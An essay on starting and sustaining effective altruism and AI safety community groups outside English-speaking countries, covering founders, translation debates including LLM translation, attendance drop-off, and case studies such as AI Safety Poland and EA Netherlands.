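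Foreigners can do well if they have lived in the country for a long time. Two foreigners ran EA Barcelona in 2025. Melanie Brennan, an Australian, studied Spanish at university and has lived in the city for about nine years, and Anthony Lara, a Colombian, grew up speaking Spanish. They also had Spanish advisers, one of whom had co-founded the group. EA Philippines had a harder time with a director who lived in Canada and was fairly new to the local community. His two colleagues spent time introducing him to the community, but he resigned within about a month because of other commitments.

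Speaking the local language and knowing people there seem to matter more for founders than being born there. Local founders don't always stay. CZEA's first chairman left to work at Google in Zurich, and Gáspár is now in London.

### Trying to start groups from outside

CEA has generally found it "very difficult" to open groups in countries that receive a lot of aid, its head of groups told an organiser who asked about this. A good organiser needs to know a lot about EA and have other skills, and such people are hard to find where there is no group. CEA therefore prefers to run online courses and communities that anyone can join, and to support people who come forward wanting to start a group.

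People who learned about EA elsewhere can start a country's first group. The founders of the three groups above learned about it on LessWrong, at an online conference or in London. CEA's online courses give people in other countries a similar chance.

LEAN tried a more direct approach. According to its *Local Effective Altruism Network's New Focus for 2019*, it helped to seed more than 100 groups from 2015, partly by setting up websites and Facebook pages for them, before it withdrew from direct support. Setting up a website does not give a group a committed organiser, and Rethink Priorities' *Local EA Group Organizers Survey 2019* found that most groups were still new and small, and might not survive if their organisers left.

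Seeding a group can fail even when the people doing it share its country and language. EA Hungary's staff supported pairs of students at two universities. One pair ran a course for eight people, and then their group went dormant. The other pair moved away, and their group lasted no more than a semester. A student group at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona did better. It gained more momentum than earlier attempts there, and one of its leaders then took an interest in running the city's AI safety group.

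Some people in AI safety are nevertheless trying to found groups in places they have chosen. In *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, Gergő invited people to help start a group in Brussels, where the European Union makes most of its AI policy. The city already had think tanks working on AI safety, but no group with paid staff. The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), which Gergő then co-directed, teamed up with two local people, one of whom had lived in Belgium for 31 years. In *Executive Director for AIS Brussels*, ENAIS advertised for a founding director at €80,000 to €120,000 a year before tax, although ENAIS had not yet secured the money. Gergő also invited objections from anyone who thought the group would do more harm than good, because a badly run group in Brussels could do more damage than one elsewhere.

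*AI Safety Hub Free Agency* proposes sending experienced founders to cities without an AI safety group for three to six months each. A local person would own the project from the start and could draw a local salary, while the visitor would do most of the setup and then advise from abroad. The proposal aims for at least four new groups in a year and describes the effort as worthwhile even if only half survive. Seoul, Kyiv and Jakarta are among the candidate cities.

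A sceptical reader replied that a founder needs local knowledge and contacts, and that the money would do more good if it gave existing advisers time to help local organisers. This objection is strong, and the proposal's examples do little to rebut it. Foreigners founded AI safety groups in Lisbon and Singapore, but the Lisbon founder says that interested people were already there and "just needed somewhere to go". In Jakarta, a WhatsApp group already exists. A visitor might well help such people organise, but these examples don't show whether one could create a group where there is no interest. Visas are another obstacle. The proposal's author says that most foreigners can stay in Egypt for only 15 days and many can stay in Rwanda for only 30.

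CEA's warning may apply less to AI safety now, because far more people have heard of the subject than had heard of EA when the older groups began. Still, after its calls for founders in particular cities, ENAIS offered to help founders anywhere, especially experienced professionals and people willing to work at least 20 hours a week. This is close to CEA's practice of waiting for a founder and then helping.

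### The groups that failed

The early years of the Czech, Hungarian and Philippine groups are well documented partly because all three groups survived. Organisers of a growing group have reasons to write about it, including their next grant application, but those whose group has closed have usually moved on.

*EA Berlin University Group* describes a group that its organisers decided to wind down after two years. Usually only three to six people came to events, including two or three organisers, so newcomers often found a nearly empty room and didn't return. Students took dozens of flyers at university fairs, but only about 5–7% of those who showed interest later came to an event. The organisers tried three campuses and different formats, but neither had much effect on attendance.

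The Berlin organisers partly blamed the city, where students live far apart, often commute for 30 to 60 minutes and have plenty of other things to do. None of the organisers liked approaching strangers or speaking in lecture halls, either, and one burned out and then went through a long depression.

The Berlin group had much in common with the successful ones. Its introductory course was the best thing it did, although many of the participants weren't students. It also got advice from CEA and went to retreats for organisers, so a good course and outside support aren't enough to make a group last. The Berlin group lacked a core of people who already enjoyed meeting, and its organisers now advise others to build that first. The Hungarian group had such a core before it advertised any courses.

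Other groups stop and start again. Effective Altruism Greece announced in March 2025 that it was being revived. EA Barcelona began as casual meetups in about 2021 and was half-dormant by 2023, when an EAIF grant paid Brennan to work on it part time. According to Brennan and Anthony's *The reality of long-term EA community building*, the group had about 20 active members by the end of that year and about 50 by 2025. The number they considered highly engaged grew more slowly, from about 12 to about 20. When the grant ended, they decided to hand the group back to volunteers in 2026 and expected it to shrink.

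## Choosing the working language and adapting the ideas

A new group has to choose a language to meet and read in. English is easier at first because courses, career guides and job adverts already exist in it. Practising English also makes it easier for members to get work abroad. But a group that works in English probably attracts mostly people who have studied or worked in another country, or want to, and some of them soon leave.

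Some organisers think an English-only group misses few good recruits. In *Translations in Brazil*, Ramiro described spending a grant on Portuguese translations and concluded that most people likely to join can read English well enough. The volunteers who run a Portuguese-language EA website said much the same in *Translations* (2022). These organisers had put a lot of work into translation, so they had little reason to understate the need for it. But many of the members they knew had found the movement through English sources, so they would rarely have met people who were kept out because they couldn't read English.

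Pablo Melchor co-founded EA Spain and runs Ayuda Efectiva, which raises money for effective charities. Melchor (2025), in *New Spanish-language book on "classical EA"*, describes English as a source of "friction" rather than a barrier. He thinks most Spaniards who would like EA speak some English but find reading a whole book in it too much effort. If he is right, a group that relies on English books can lose people who would have understood them.

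Working in the local language takes more than a translator. A research group at a university in Uberlândia, Brazil, planned an online course that did not require English, but had to build the first syllabus around a 2015 handbook because so little newer material existed in Portuguese. Luan Rafael later got $3,000 to translate BlueDot Impact's AI alignment course, but the text was ready before there were enough people to teach it. He reported on Manifund, a funding platform, that the planned online programme had not started, one university study group seemed inactive and another was unsure how to continue. A third group was reviving and wanted the material. Most of the next steps after a course like this, such as research programmes and jobs, are in English.

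Many groups end up using two languages, as in Japan, where the AI safety community includes both English and Japanese speakers. One visitor who can't follow the local language is enough to make ten people switch to English, and then the least fluent members talk less. Over time the group can split into foreigners who meet in English and locals who meet separately or stop coming. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens. Organisers can instead teach beginners in the local language, as EA Poland does with its translated programmes, and hold research discussions in English. Newcomers can then ask basic questions more easily, while the others practise the English they will need at work.

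### The case for waiting

After a year looking into EA's prospects in China, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (Todd, 2018) that most translation should wait. He thought translating into French was fairly safe, but that Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic should wait longest.

His main worry was that first impressions are hard to undo, which he called "lock in". For example, many people still believed 80,000 Hours mainly advised earning a lot and giving it away, although it had repeatedly said that this was usually not the best option. In China, a bad start could also lead to censorship.

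Good translation also needs people who write well in the language and understand EA in depth, and there were few of them. The first Chinese term for "effective altruism" implied great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology. One possible term for "existential risk" differed by only one character from the title of a computer game.

Todd also thought many of the English texts were out of date. He considered *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's popular introduction, too focused on donations and global health, so translating it would spread a version of EA that its leaders had moved away from. He recommended talking to small numbers of people first. Once a community had about 100 members, they could write texts and test them on one another, and only then publish, starting with books and podcasts.

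Jonas Vollmer, who had led the EA Foundation in Germany and Switzerland, agreed from experience. German editions of MacAskill's book and one by the philosopher Peter Singer had appeared, but much of the more advanced material existed only in English. Journalists kept asking about donations, and the foundation found it hard to correct the impression that EA was only about giving. This is good evidence that first impressions last, but weaker evidence against translation, because by Todd's own account the same misunderstanding had taken hold in Britain and the United States without any translation.

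The commenter David Moss replied that most of Todd's arguments were against mass publicity. A reading group of a dozen people can use a translated essay without advertising it, and Moss knew several organisers who wanted texts for that purpose. Todd admitted that he was combining translation with mass publicity, but said that in practice people who translate a lot also publish their translations widely.

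A Czech organiser pointed out that during a wait, the people best able to adapt EA to a new country may lose interest, since they could also do research, start companies or move abroad. Todd's advice to build contacts with the English-speaking core first was also expensive to follow. On an academic salary alone, this organiser would have spent more than a month's disposable income to attend the Oxford conference, even with a large discount on the ticket. Todd answered that the Czechs had partly followed his advice anyway, since their founders already knew the English texts well.

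A Chinese reader living in the West broadly agreed with Todd but doubted that personal recruitment was the safe option in China. The reader's missionary friends had said about ten years earlier that the police monitored their meetings, which they kept under 20 people.

Todd later wrote that he might have been too negative about smaller and culturally closer countries, and now favoured expansion more than before. He still wanted a capable native-speaking team to come first, followed by heavy investment. Since few people want to translate without such a team, the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much to publish before the team is in place.

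### What the translation projects achieved

Open Philanthropy decided not to delay translation. Eli Rose, who worked on its grants for catastrophic risks, accepted that some languages were politically risky but saw no reason to hold back in French, Spanish or Japanese. Rose (2022) argued in *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content* that a translator acts as a miniature copy of the author, and can choose the best essay in a hundred to translate.

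The programme made about 40 grants totalling around $950,000. It stopped funding part-time translators in November 2023 because its staff could not manage so many small projects, and asked for full-time teams instead. By March 2024, Open Philanthropy estimated its total funding for translation projects at about $1.5 million. Good Ventures, its partner foundation, also lists a grant of $653,072 to Tlön, a small organisation that translates EA material into several languages.

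Nobody knows how many people this money brought into useful work. One reader suggested delaying the grants for some languages at random and comparing the results. Rose declined because delay seemed harmful and the languages were too few and too different for a useful comparison. That was reasonable, but it leaves only word counts, web traffic and the translators' own impressions as evidence of the grants' effect.

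By 2022 the Portuguese-language website had nearly 400 posts but only about 25,000 views a year, or around 60 per post. Its volunteers reported that the number of translators had fallen from seven to two. Ramiro's project published about 56,100 words of translations on another site. The Uberlândia course could use them, but they attracted less attention than he had hoped. He concluded that unless a translation supports a larger community project, advertising is probably a better use of the money. He had not yet run the evaluation he planned for the end of the first year.

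Translators' quality was hard to judge in advance. *EA content in French* (EA France, 2023) describes a test in which seven professional translators, two agencies and one EA member translated the same 500 words. Three judges marked the results without seeing the names and chose the best two, but one of those two, from an agency, did poor work on the real articles. Open Philanthropy's small Portuguese trial found no clear difference between professionals and bilingual EA members. A Russian team found that Google Translate made fewer mistakes than 80% of the translators who applied, and hired two people from the community instead. The team warned that most readers don't notice when a fluent sentence means something different from the original. A judge who mainly checks whether a translation reads well could easily miss the same errors.

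The texts did go out of date, as Todd had predicted. 80,000 Hours' *Translations of our content* warns that some translations no longer match the English text, and the Spanish career guide chapters it lists date from 2017. Ramiro knew of someone who asked to translate an essay from the movement's handbook. The organisation that first published the essay advised against translating it because the organisation's views had changed.

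Original writing in the local language avoids some of these problems. Melchor wrote *Altruismo racional* in Spanish after seeing how little interest publishers had in translations. The Spanish editions of *The Scout Mindset* and *What We Owe the Future*, two books popular in EA, had nine and six Amazon reviews worldwide. His publisher thought a Spanish author with a local following would sell much better than a foreign one few Spaniards had heard of. Melchor limited the book to one idea, that ordinary people in rich countries can save lives by giving well, and left out AI and future generations.

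After publication, Melchor said the Spanish media's interest in effective giving was "close to zero", although the book had already led to some good opportunities. He hasn't given sales or donation figures that would show whether the book did better than a translation.

Spanish now has a good deal of both translated and original material. Pablo Stafforini once considered working on Spanish outreach but worried that anyone receptive to EA would already speak English, according to a comment in an early forum thread, *Non-English language effective altruism (including a list of venues)*. He went on to direct Tlön, and in March 2025 he and two colleagues announced a Spanish library with more than 650,000 words of translations. He, Melchor and Laura González had already started a podcast of interviews with Spanish-speaking experts, which needs no translation. Tlön has since added libraries in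 Italian, Japanese, Korean and Turkish.

### When a translation costs three dollars

A first draft of a translation now costs almost nothing. In *Translating everything with LLMs*, a Dutch speaker used Claude Sonnet 4 to translate a long essay on AI into 17 languages for about $45, or less than $3 each. By comparison, the Portuguese volunteers valued translation at €0.13 a word. At that rate, the 67,000 words in EA France's project would cost about €8,700.

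Friends who read the results found them usable but clumsy. The Polish version was quite readable apart from a few odd phrases. The French one had the right content but was unpleasant to read, and the Greek one translated idioms word for word. A technical limit also cut off parts of several translations, and an organiser who didn't check them against the original could have missed the gaps.

The worst errors were in single words. For "alignment", the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, Claude Sonnet 4 used a Polish word for levelling or evening out. Polish EA members had already debated the term at length and settled on *dostosowywanie*, roughly "making something suitable for a purpose". A short glossary would have prevented the mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and newer ones may well write more naturally.

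Machine-translated drafts weaken Todd's point about outdated texts, because a group can translate an article again whenever the English changes. They help less with the shortage of skilled people, because someone still has to check them. Konstantin Pilz, who ran a German project for three months, found that proofreading took the most time and that only people who knew EA could do it. In *Translating EA online content* (2022), he also found a machine draft clearly worse than one a translator had worked on, though the software has since gone through several generations.

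Machine translation also changes the argument about first impressions. *In favor of an AI-powered translation button on the EA Forum* (Pham, 2024) asked for a way to read the forum in any language, and a reader replied that Chrome already offered one. Pham and the reader disagreed about whether Chrome's translations were good enough. Either way, someone in Warsaw can already read most English EA articles in rough Polish, so a group that delays its own translation no longer prevents people from seeing a bad one first.

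A small group would probably use its time best by agreeing on about 25 key terms, as Pilz suggested, and checking the few texts its course depends on. It can leave the rest of the translation to software. More translated text won't bring more readers by itself, as Ramiro found when translation was still expensive.

### Changing the argument as well as the words

Todd suggested that organisers imagine what MacAskill would have written if he were Chinese. Instead of Singer, such an author might quote Mozi, who wrote about concern for all people around 400 BC. Chinese readers expect more historical comparisons than English readers do. China bars foreign non-profits from raising money there, so an introduction built around donating to charities in Africa would be a poor choice.

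Singer's views cause a different problem in Germany. He has argued that parents may sometimes be justified in ending the life of a severely disabled newborn, an especially painful subject in a country where the Nazis murdered disabled children. Vollmer said that many media articles about EA quoted these views, and found it very hard to counter the impression that EA was mainly Singer's philosophy put into practice. German groups therefore have good reason to introduce the movement through other authors.

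One organiser in the Middle East told interviewers that the state limited charitable giving, so the group was looking for ways to work with mosques and existing religious traditions of giving. Many Muslims already pay *zakat*, a yearly contribution that Islam requires of those who can afford it. A speaker there could spend less time on whether to give and more on which uses of the money help most, although some donors will want religious guidance on who may receive it.

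Standard EA texts often tell readers that they are rich by world standards and can easily give away 10% of their income. That is true of most people in Madrid but not in Manila, and organisers have said that the 10% pledge suits groups in poor countries less well. Arguments about future generations may also be hard to make in poor countries, where someone whose cousin can't afford a doctor may reasonably ask why a person born in 300 years should come first. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have compared how people in rich and poor countries respond to these arguments. The Portuguese-language volunteers, whose potential readers include Africans, publish on many causes but keep returning to what one of them called "uncontroversial altruism".

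Guesses about national character can easily be wrong. In the early thread where Stafforini voiced his doubts, one Swede thought EA had grown slowly in Sweden because high taxes and a large welfare state left less room for private charity. Another blamed a Marxist suspicion of individual solutions. A third commenter doubted that a country's charitable tradition mattered much, because many early EA members had never done traditional charity work. Each explanation would call for a different introductory talk, but none of the three commenters had tested such a talk.

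Pilz held a small competition for a German word for "longtermism", the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and then surveyed some of the public about the entries. EA France's sensible rule for bigger changes is to adapt examples freely but mark every change so that the original author can find it. The Portuguese volunteers try not to alter anything the author said. This protects the author's meaning, but it can keep examples that are remote from some readers' lives, such as American counterterrorism spending for a reader in Mozambique.

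### Conferences and leading voices

Whatever language a group uses locally, its members mostly need English at international events. Andrew complained on the EA Forum that many EA Global conferences and AI safety workshops run mainly in English without routine interpretation, and that ideas from Latin American events often fail to reach the wider movement as a result. He gave no figures, but the problem is plausible, especially for people who read English well but rarely speak it.

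Translation software may soon help people follow talks. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison tried Google Meet's new speech translation, which handled six languages and "kind-of worked" between two laptops but not between a phone and a tablet. By August the translation company DeepL was offering live translated captions for Meet, according to Machine Translate's *August 2026 newsletter* (2026). But people go to conferences largely for private conversations with possible employers and funders, where a delay after every sentence is a disadvantage. Captions also don't help people who were refused a visa or can't afford the flight.

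Regional events avoid many of these problems. The organisers of the stalled Portuguese AI course also held a conference in Brazil that drew about 200 people and had AI safety as one of its main subjects. An event like that can introduce Brazilians to one another, but it probably attracts fewer of the foreign funders and employers whom some of them need to meet.

Language may also affect who becomes a leader in EA. In 2023 a French co-director of EA Switzerland argued that native English speakers are over-represented among EA's leading voices. People who speak a second language often express their thoughts less precisely, so they sound less convincing or clever. They also avoid asking others to slow down or repeat themselves, because doing so can look incompetent. Leaders and grantmakers then choose people they find easy to understand, which keeps native speakers over-represented. The Czech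 organiser who answered Todd had made a similar complaint five years earlier.

The evidence for this is mostly personal experience. When the co-director described the problem to several people, many non-native speakers said they recognised it and many native speakers acknowledged it. This suggests the discomfort is real and common, but doesn't show how many good people EA has overlooked. One critic replied that clear English is among the most important skills for most professional EA jobs, so native speakers will naturally hold more of them, just as tall people play more basketball. Another reader answered that academics and technology founders need English about as much, yet seem to have more varied native languages, though neither commenter had counted the native and non-native speakers in these fields.

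Another commenter suspected that universities explain more than language does. English-language universities dominate the lists of the world's best, and EA organisations like to hire their recent graduates. In many other countries, talented students are spread across ordinary universities, where employers abroad find them harder to spot. Comparing native and non-native English speakers who graduated from Oxford could help separate the two explanations. The non-native speakers should still do worse if accent and confidence matter most, but the gap should nearly close if the university matters most.

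The co-director's own best example fits the second explanation better. Someone had said a Swiss project was hard to assess because they didn't know how selective it was, whereas they had a much better sense of this for American projects. Publishing the number of applicants and how the organisers chose among them might have solved that problem, but perfect English would not have.

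## Why introductory talks and meetups lose momentum

Many people who come to one of a group's events never come to a second, whatever language the group works in. Organisers often explain this with a "funnel", a series of stages, with some people leaving at each one. People hear about EA or AI safety, learn the main ideas, commit to acting on them, and then act, usually by changing jobs or giving money.

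Each stage needs a different kind of activity. A talk or a stall at a university fair can introduce people to the ideas, but learning them takes weeks of reading and discussion. Commitment seems to come mostly from friendships with other members, career planning and conferences. Acting on the ideas depends on whether a suitable job, charity or project is available. A group that runs only talks therefore supports the first stage and does little to help people through the later ones.

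Organisers are short of time, so they have to choose between stages. In the hours it takes to persuade one stranger that EA is reasonable, an organiser might help a committed member write a detailed career plan. A common piece of advice, at least for student groups, is to take a few people through every stage rather than move everyone on by one. New groups tend to do the opposite, and in the 2019 survey of organisers they were more likely than older groups to focus mainly on recruitment and less likely to focus on careers. That makes sense in the first year, when a group has hardly anyone to advise, but groups can continue out of habit after that.

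### Where people leave

The same survey gives a rough idea of how many people a group has at each stage.

| | Median group | Average group | All groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took part in anything in the past year | 50 | 102 | 14,392 |
| Came to an event knowing little or nothing about EA | 30 | 61 | 8,304 |
| Attend regularly | 10 | 16 | 2,124 |
| Highly engaged with EA, in the organiser's view | 6 | 11 | 1,498 |
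| Expected to choose a career on EA grounds | 5 | 9 | 1,236 |
| Have taken the Giving What We Can pledge, usually 10% of income | 2 | 5 | 502 |

The figures in the first column are separate medians, so they can't be read as 50 people coming in, 40 drifting off and six committing. The group with the median number of total participants may be far from the median for committed members, and nobody followed the same 50 people through the year.

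The rows also cover different periods. The top two count people over 12 months, while the six highly engaged members are all those the group had at the time, including people who joined years before. The median group was three years old, so six members would mean about two a year. The group probably wasn't responsible for all of them. People most often found a group through a personal invitation or because they already knew about EA and went looking for one, so some were convinced before they arrived. Some organisers probably also counted themselves, as the founders of EA Philippines did. A typical group may therefore have gained only about one committed person a year through its own efforts.

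Attendance records from London are better evidence of when people stop coming, because they track individuals. Of about 1,300 people who came to EA events there from 2016 to 2018, roughly three-quarters came once and 10% came four times or more. London may be an extreme case. An organiser elsewhere guessed that fewer than a quarter of their own group's attendees came only once in a year, but had no data.

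### Why they don't come back

Talks and giving games had the largest audiences in 2019. (In a giving game, the audience decides which charity receives a small sum provided by someone else.) Both demand little of people, which makes them easy to attend but is also their weakness. Someone who enjoys a talk can often do nothing further except wait for the next one a month later. A course meets again within a week, with the same seven people, who will notice if someone is missing.

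Newcomers and regulars also want different things from an event. Regulars get bored and stop coming if the speaker explains the basics again, but newcomers can't follow the talk without them. Organisers can invite newcomers half an hour early for an introduction, or hold separate events, though a group of 12 is hardly large enough to split.

Introductory events could keep attracting new people for years in London, but not in a small city. Even the Netherlands has only about 750 active effective altruism members among some 18 million people. At that rate, a city of 200,000 would have about eight. Organisers could meet all of them within a few months, and after that most introductory talks would reach people who aren't interested or already know the material. AI safety currently has a larger pool to draw on, because programmers with no interest in charity will still come to hear about AI.

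Running events doesn't get much easier with practice. An organiser can reuse the slides but still has to find a speaker, book a room and advertise each time. One organiser, who had about ten hours a week for everything to do with EA, described putting on several talks to attract new people, but only the core team came. The other members had time for little more than one weekly social or discussion. If a talk doesn't bring in a new helper, the same few people have to organise the next one.

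Even keen members may find nothing to do next. Organisers surveyed in 2017 mentioned a lack of high-impact activities for members among their problems. *EA Netherlands*, by the Dutch national group's directors (Herbert and mariekedev, 2026), describes a mathematics graduate who moved into AI safety research when the country had few junior posts in the field. He said he probably wouldn't have made the change without the group's co-working space and the people around it. In a country with fewer jobs and no such space, someone like him would probably have moved abroad or given up.

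### What organisers thought worked

The 2019 survey also asked organisers which events had gone well or badly. Discussion groups got more praise than criticism, and one-to-one conversations got no criticism. Career workshops and socials both got more criticism than praise. The samples were tiny, with only 12 comments about socials in total, and many organisers left the question blank.

These comments are also organisers' impressions rather than measured results. Discussion groups and one-to-one conversations attract people who are already keen, so they would be pleasant to run even if they changed nobody's mind. Socials may fail with strangers but work well for people who know one another. Advice for student groups rates socials highly for making friends, especially if they are held on the same evening every week and include free pizza.

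The poor view of career workshops is more surprising, because organisers most often named giving people career information as their group's main focus. A likely explanation is that a workshop has to offer a nurse, a lawyer and a physics student the same exercises, while a conversation can deal with one person's options. Organisers may also have lacked the training to run workshops well, since career coaching was among the things they wanted help with.

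### AI Safety Poland

Poland later had a group that could fill its events but struggled to keep people active afterwards. According to *Reach the university that trained close to 20% of OpenAI early employees*, an earlier Manifund funding proposal, the country had no AI safety organisation, although 10 of 50 early OpenAI employees were Polish. Then two members of the Polish EA community, Marcel Windys and Jakub Nowak, opened a Slack workspace for people interested in AI safety. EA Poland became the project's fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering its money.

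AI Safety Poland (2026) attributes its early growth to two people who joined next. Jakub Kryś, a researcher in London, offered career advice to Poles who wanted to work in the field. Patryk Wielopolski, who was on a career break, knew many people in Polish universities and machine learning. EA Poland (2025) reports that Wielopolski found ML4Good, a short intensive course on AI safety, through a career conversation he had booked with Kryś. He also became one of the group's main organisers. Few talks achieve as much as that conversation did, although someone so well connected might have found the group anyway.

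The team ran webinars, two technical workshops and a meetup at a Polish machine learning conference. Most of this growth took place in about six weeks, according to EA Poland's director, Szulc (2025). Szulc did not expect EA Poland to spend more than two to four hours a week on the project in 2026.

In February and March 2026 the volunteers held meetups with talks in four cities, mostly with a local partner. About 35 people came in Warsaw, where the room was too small for the more than 90 who had shown interest. About 50 came in Poznań, 85 in Kraków and 160 in Wrocław, where the audience was mostly students, researchers and people from the IT industry. These numbers are approximate. AI Safety Poland's event page for Poznań lists 69 people as having gone, but sign-up pages can overstate attendance. The volunteers also ran five webinars that quarter, revived a reading club and arranged a last-minute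 social in Warsaw, for which 13 people signed up.

The four meetups had about 330 attendances in total. Over the same quarter, monthly Slack users rose from 85 to 120, and the number who posted rose from 45 to 60. Even if all 15 additional posters had come from the meetups, which is unlikely, that would be one for about every 22 attendances.

The organisers judged that activity on the Slack was low and came mainly from newcomers and a handful of very active members. The Slack had some value as the only Polish-language space for AI safety online, but activity there wasn't leading to more activity. They planned to find two or three people to look after particular channels, start at least two regular features that didn't depend on the organisers posting, and try again to pair members for one-to-one conversations, after an earlier attempt with a matching service evidently hadn't lasted.

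This diagnosis drew on advice in *Building an Impact Focused Community* (Xia, Balderson and Lucchese, 2025), which is based largely on experience running Hive, a global online community for people who campaign for farmed animals. *Building an Impact Focused Community* estimates that a thriving community often needs at least one person to put in 15 to 25 hours a week or more, though five to ten may be enough for a small trial. The Polish volunteers were trying to sustain a Slack, meetups, webinars and a reading club at once. Nowak had just become executive director half time, with about 20 hours a week for all of it.

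The volunteers decided that one large event in Warsaw would attract better speakers and participants than several small meetups around the country, and would make better use of their time. They made it a high priority, along with the Slack and career advice, and gave further city meetups a lower priority. Money was a constraint, because their only grant at the time was $4,800 from BlueDot Impact, mostly for five local meetups.

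AI Safety Poland didn't stop the city meetups altogether. It advertised another in Kraków for 29 June, this time with five six-minute talks, followed by questions to all the speakers and pizza. Shorter talks leave more time for people to meet, and it's probably easier for an organiser to find five people willing to speak for six minutes than one willing to prepare an hour-long talk.

By the summer, the project had its own foundation, and AI Safety Poland's *Save the Date!* (2026) had announced the larger event, Warsaw AI Safety Day, for 24 October. It was planned for almost 250 people, with a programme focused more on networking than lectures. There seems to be no public account yet of how many people came or what they did next.

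The volunteers modelled their plan on the Zurich AI Safety Day, which brought together more than 200 people in September 2025. *Learnings from the Zurich AI Safety Day* reports that 80% of attendees decided on concrete next steps, but that figure covers only the 34% of attendees (85 people) who filled in the feedback form. If nobody else made a plan, the share would be about 27%. The form also recorded only what people intended to do, and people often don't follow through.

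At the Zurich event, two-thirds of respondents chose one-to-one networking as one of the most meaningful parts of the day, and half chose a fair where more than 20 organisations had stalls. The fair addresses one weakness of ordinary talks by letting visitors ask employers about jobs on the spot. The organisers had also aimed for about 60% experienced people and 40% newcomers, so newcomers had plenty of people to learn from. But the organisers' funding was confirmed only a month before the event, and they didn't get round to explaining some of the networking features in the event app, which made it harder for people to find the right person to talk to.

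Zurich's organisers thought well enough of the format to expand it, and *Save the date* (Santos, mariuswenk and patrickwidmann, 2026) announced a two-day event for more than 300 people in November 2026. But people can lose interest after a conference just as they do after a talk, because both are single events. The Polish group's career advice may matter more than the number of attendees, if the group can talk with the most interested people in the weeks after the conference.

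### Do retreats hold people better?

Indonesia's EA community had grown to more than 90 members in Jakarta, Bandung and other cities, but they mostly met at monthly online seminars and two-hour meetups. EA Indonesia found these useful for passing on knowledge but too short for people to get to know one another. In April 2025 it held its first weekend retreat, for 22 people, in a hostel in central Jakarta. CEA offered $48 a head for up to 20 people. EA Indonesia charged participants who weren't volunteering about $3 each, partly to make sure that people who signed up would come.

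Nine participants knew EA very well, eight knew something about it and five knew very little. Several of the experienced participants were frustrated at having to explain the basics repeatedly. The longer event evidently didn't solve the problem of mixing newcomers with regulars, and may have made it worse because nobody could leave after two hours. The organisers suggested setting required reading or running separate tracks next time. A session on recent news from the wider movement went well, probably because it was new even to many of the regulars.

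The organisers reported that people's energy and motivation lasted well beyond the weekend. They also admitted that they hadn't kept good records of discussions or people's plans, which made following up harder. The retreat probably strengthened friendships, as several participants said, but it is unknown whether anyone changed jobs or started a project because of it.

EA Serbia and EA Hungary had tried a simpler version in August 2024, near the Serbian town of Subotica. Seventeen people from six countries came for three days and paid €150 to €200 each for rooms, meals and travel. The organisers didn't have to apply for a grant, and they had little to plan because participants proposed sessions and voted on them during the retreat. Everyone who filled in the survey was likely to recommend the retreat, which is encouraging, but people tend to give generous ratings after a weekend with new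 friends.

The Serbian retreat also pooled members from several small communities, which made up for the shortage of interested people in any one place. The price is a drawback, since a student in Belgrade might mind paying €150 even if a working programmer may not. A group that charges everyone the full cost will tend to attract the same well-off people each time. One organiser thought that with so few participants, it would be easy to spot someone who needed help with the cost.

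On this evidence, retreats suit people who already know the basics and want company, but do little to show newcomers a next step. Neither group has published figures on what its participants did later.

### City groups or national programmes

Retreats, webinars and career advice can serve a whole country, while a monthly meetup serves one city. But many national groups spend much of their time supporting city groups. Around 2023, an organiser who knew the London attendance figures argued this was a mistake.

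In this organiser's view, most people who discover EA online or through a friend want to do more good, but a city group mainly offers them a community. People with families, jobs and friends often don't need another community, so they stay away, and the organisers plan more of what the attendees like. Only half of the respondents to the movement's 2020 survey belonged to a local group. A national group could reach the others, including people who live far from any large city, through career advice, professional networks, newsletters and help for new organisations.

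A researcher who works on that survey replied that local groups matter most to the most committed people. In 2020, 69% of highly engaged respondents were members of one, compared with 31% of the least engaged. Most people outside groups also didn't seem to have rejected them. In 2018, when the survey last asked, only 9% of respondents who knew of a group nearby said they didn't want to be involved, and a third of those who knew of none wanted to join one. Respondents also named local groups as the second most important factor in keeping them in EA.

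The gap between 69% and 31% doesn't show that groups make people committed, because committed people go looking for groups. People whom organisers never see are also unlikely to answer an EA survey. The organiser responded that high engagement may show how interested people are in EA rather than how much good they do. Still, the 2018 answers weaken the claim that most people outside groups don't want them. In a small country with one large city, the national and city groups will mostly serve the same people. A commenter from such a country thought it needed regular in-person meetings, perhaps once a quarter.

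EA Netherlands divides its audience into three groups. Newcomers get advertising, an introductory course and events with outside partners. About 40 local organisers get mentoring, quarterly meetings and a yearly retreat. Practitioners, the group's term for people who already apply EA in their work and lives, get a co-working space in Amsterdam and conferences. Herbert and mariekedev estimate that about 130 people are making commitments such as career changes or large pledges, and that about 86 already have high-impact jobs or give substantial amounts.

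The split makes it easier to see what an event is good for. The only event that succeeded in reaching outsiders in 2025 was one on women's empowerment, which EA Netherlands ran with organisations working on global health and women's incomes. Of the 26 people who came, 54% were new to EA. Three AI safety co-working days drew 44 people in total, but only 9% were new. They failed as outreach but helped people already in the field work together. A group with a single mailing list and a single monthly event could easily have counted all four events as outreach.

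EA Netherlands also paid independent researchers to interview 24 people who had been involved with it over the previous three or four years. The interviewers didn't know which organisation's work they were evaluating, so they couldn't steer people towards praising it. Eighteen of the 24 linked the group to a change in their career or education. A sense of belonging, the introductory course and meeting people in person seemed to matter most. Because these people had all engaged with the group, the interviews are better evidence of why people stay than of why others leave.

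In 2026 the directors adopted the slogan "build the room before we fill it". Advertising was bringing in more applicants, but the course was mostly online, and the co-working space was the group's only regular in-person activity. They planned to try a version of the course in Amsterdam and to hold events more often, timed for the end of each course, so that graduates would have somewhere to go. This somewhat weakens the case for national programmes, because a group with a popular national course still found it needed more chances for people to meet. Volunteers would struggle to copy the whole arrangement, which cost about €197,000 over the grant period, including pay for two directors working four days a week each.

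### Six talks or one course

A group with few volunteers may have time for a series of talks or a course, but not both. EA Karvonia, the invented group described earlier, could put about 90 organiser hours into either. In this comparison, a committed member is someone who would count towards the target in the group's statement of purpose, for example by starting a relevant job they wouldn't have taken without the group.

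| | Six monthly talks | One eight-week course |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Finding speakers and rooms, or choosing participants | 30 hours | 10 hours |
| Running the evenings or sessions | 36 hours | 40 hours |
| Reminders and administration | included above | 10 hours |
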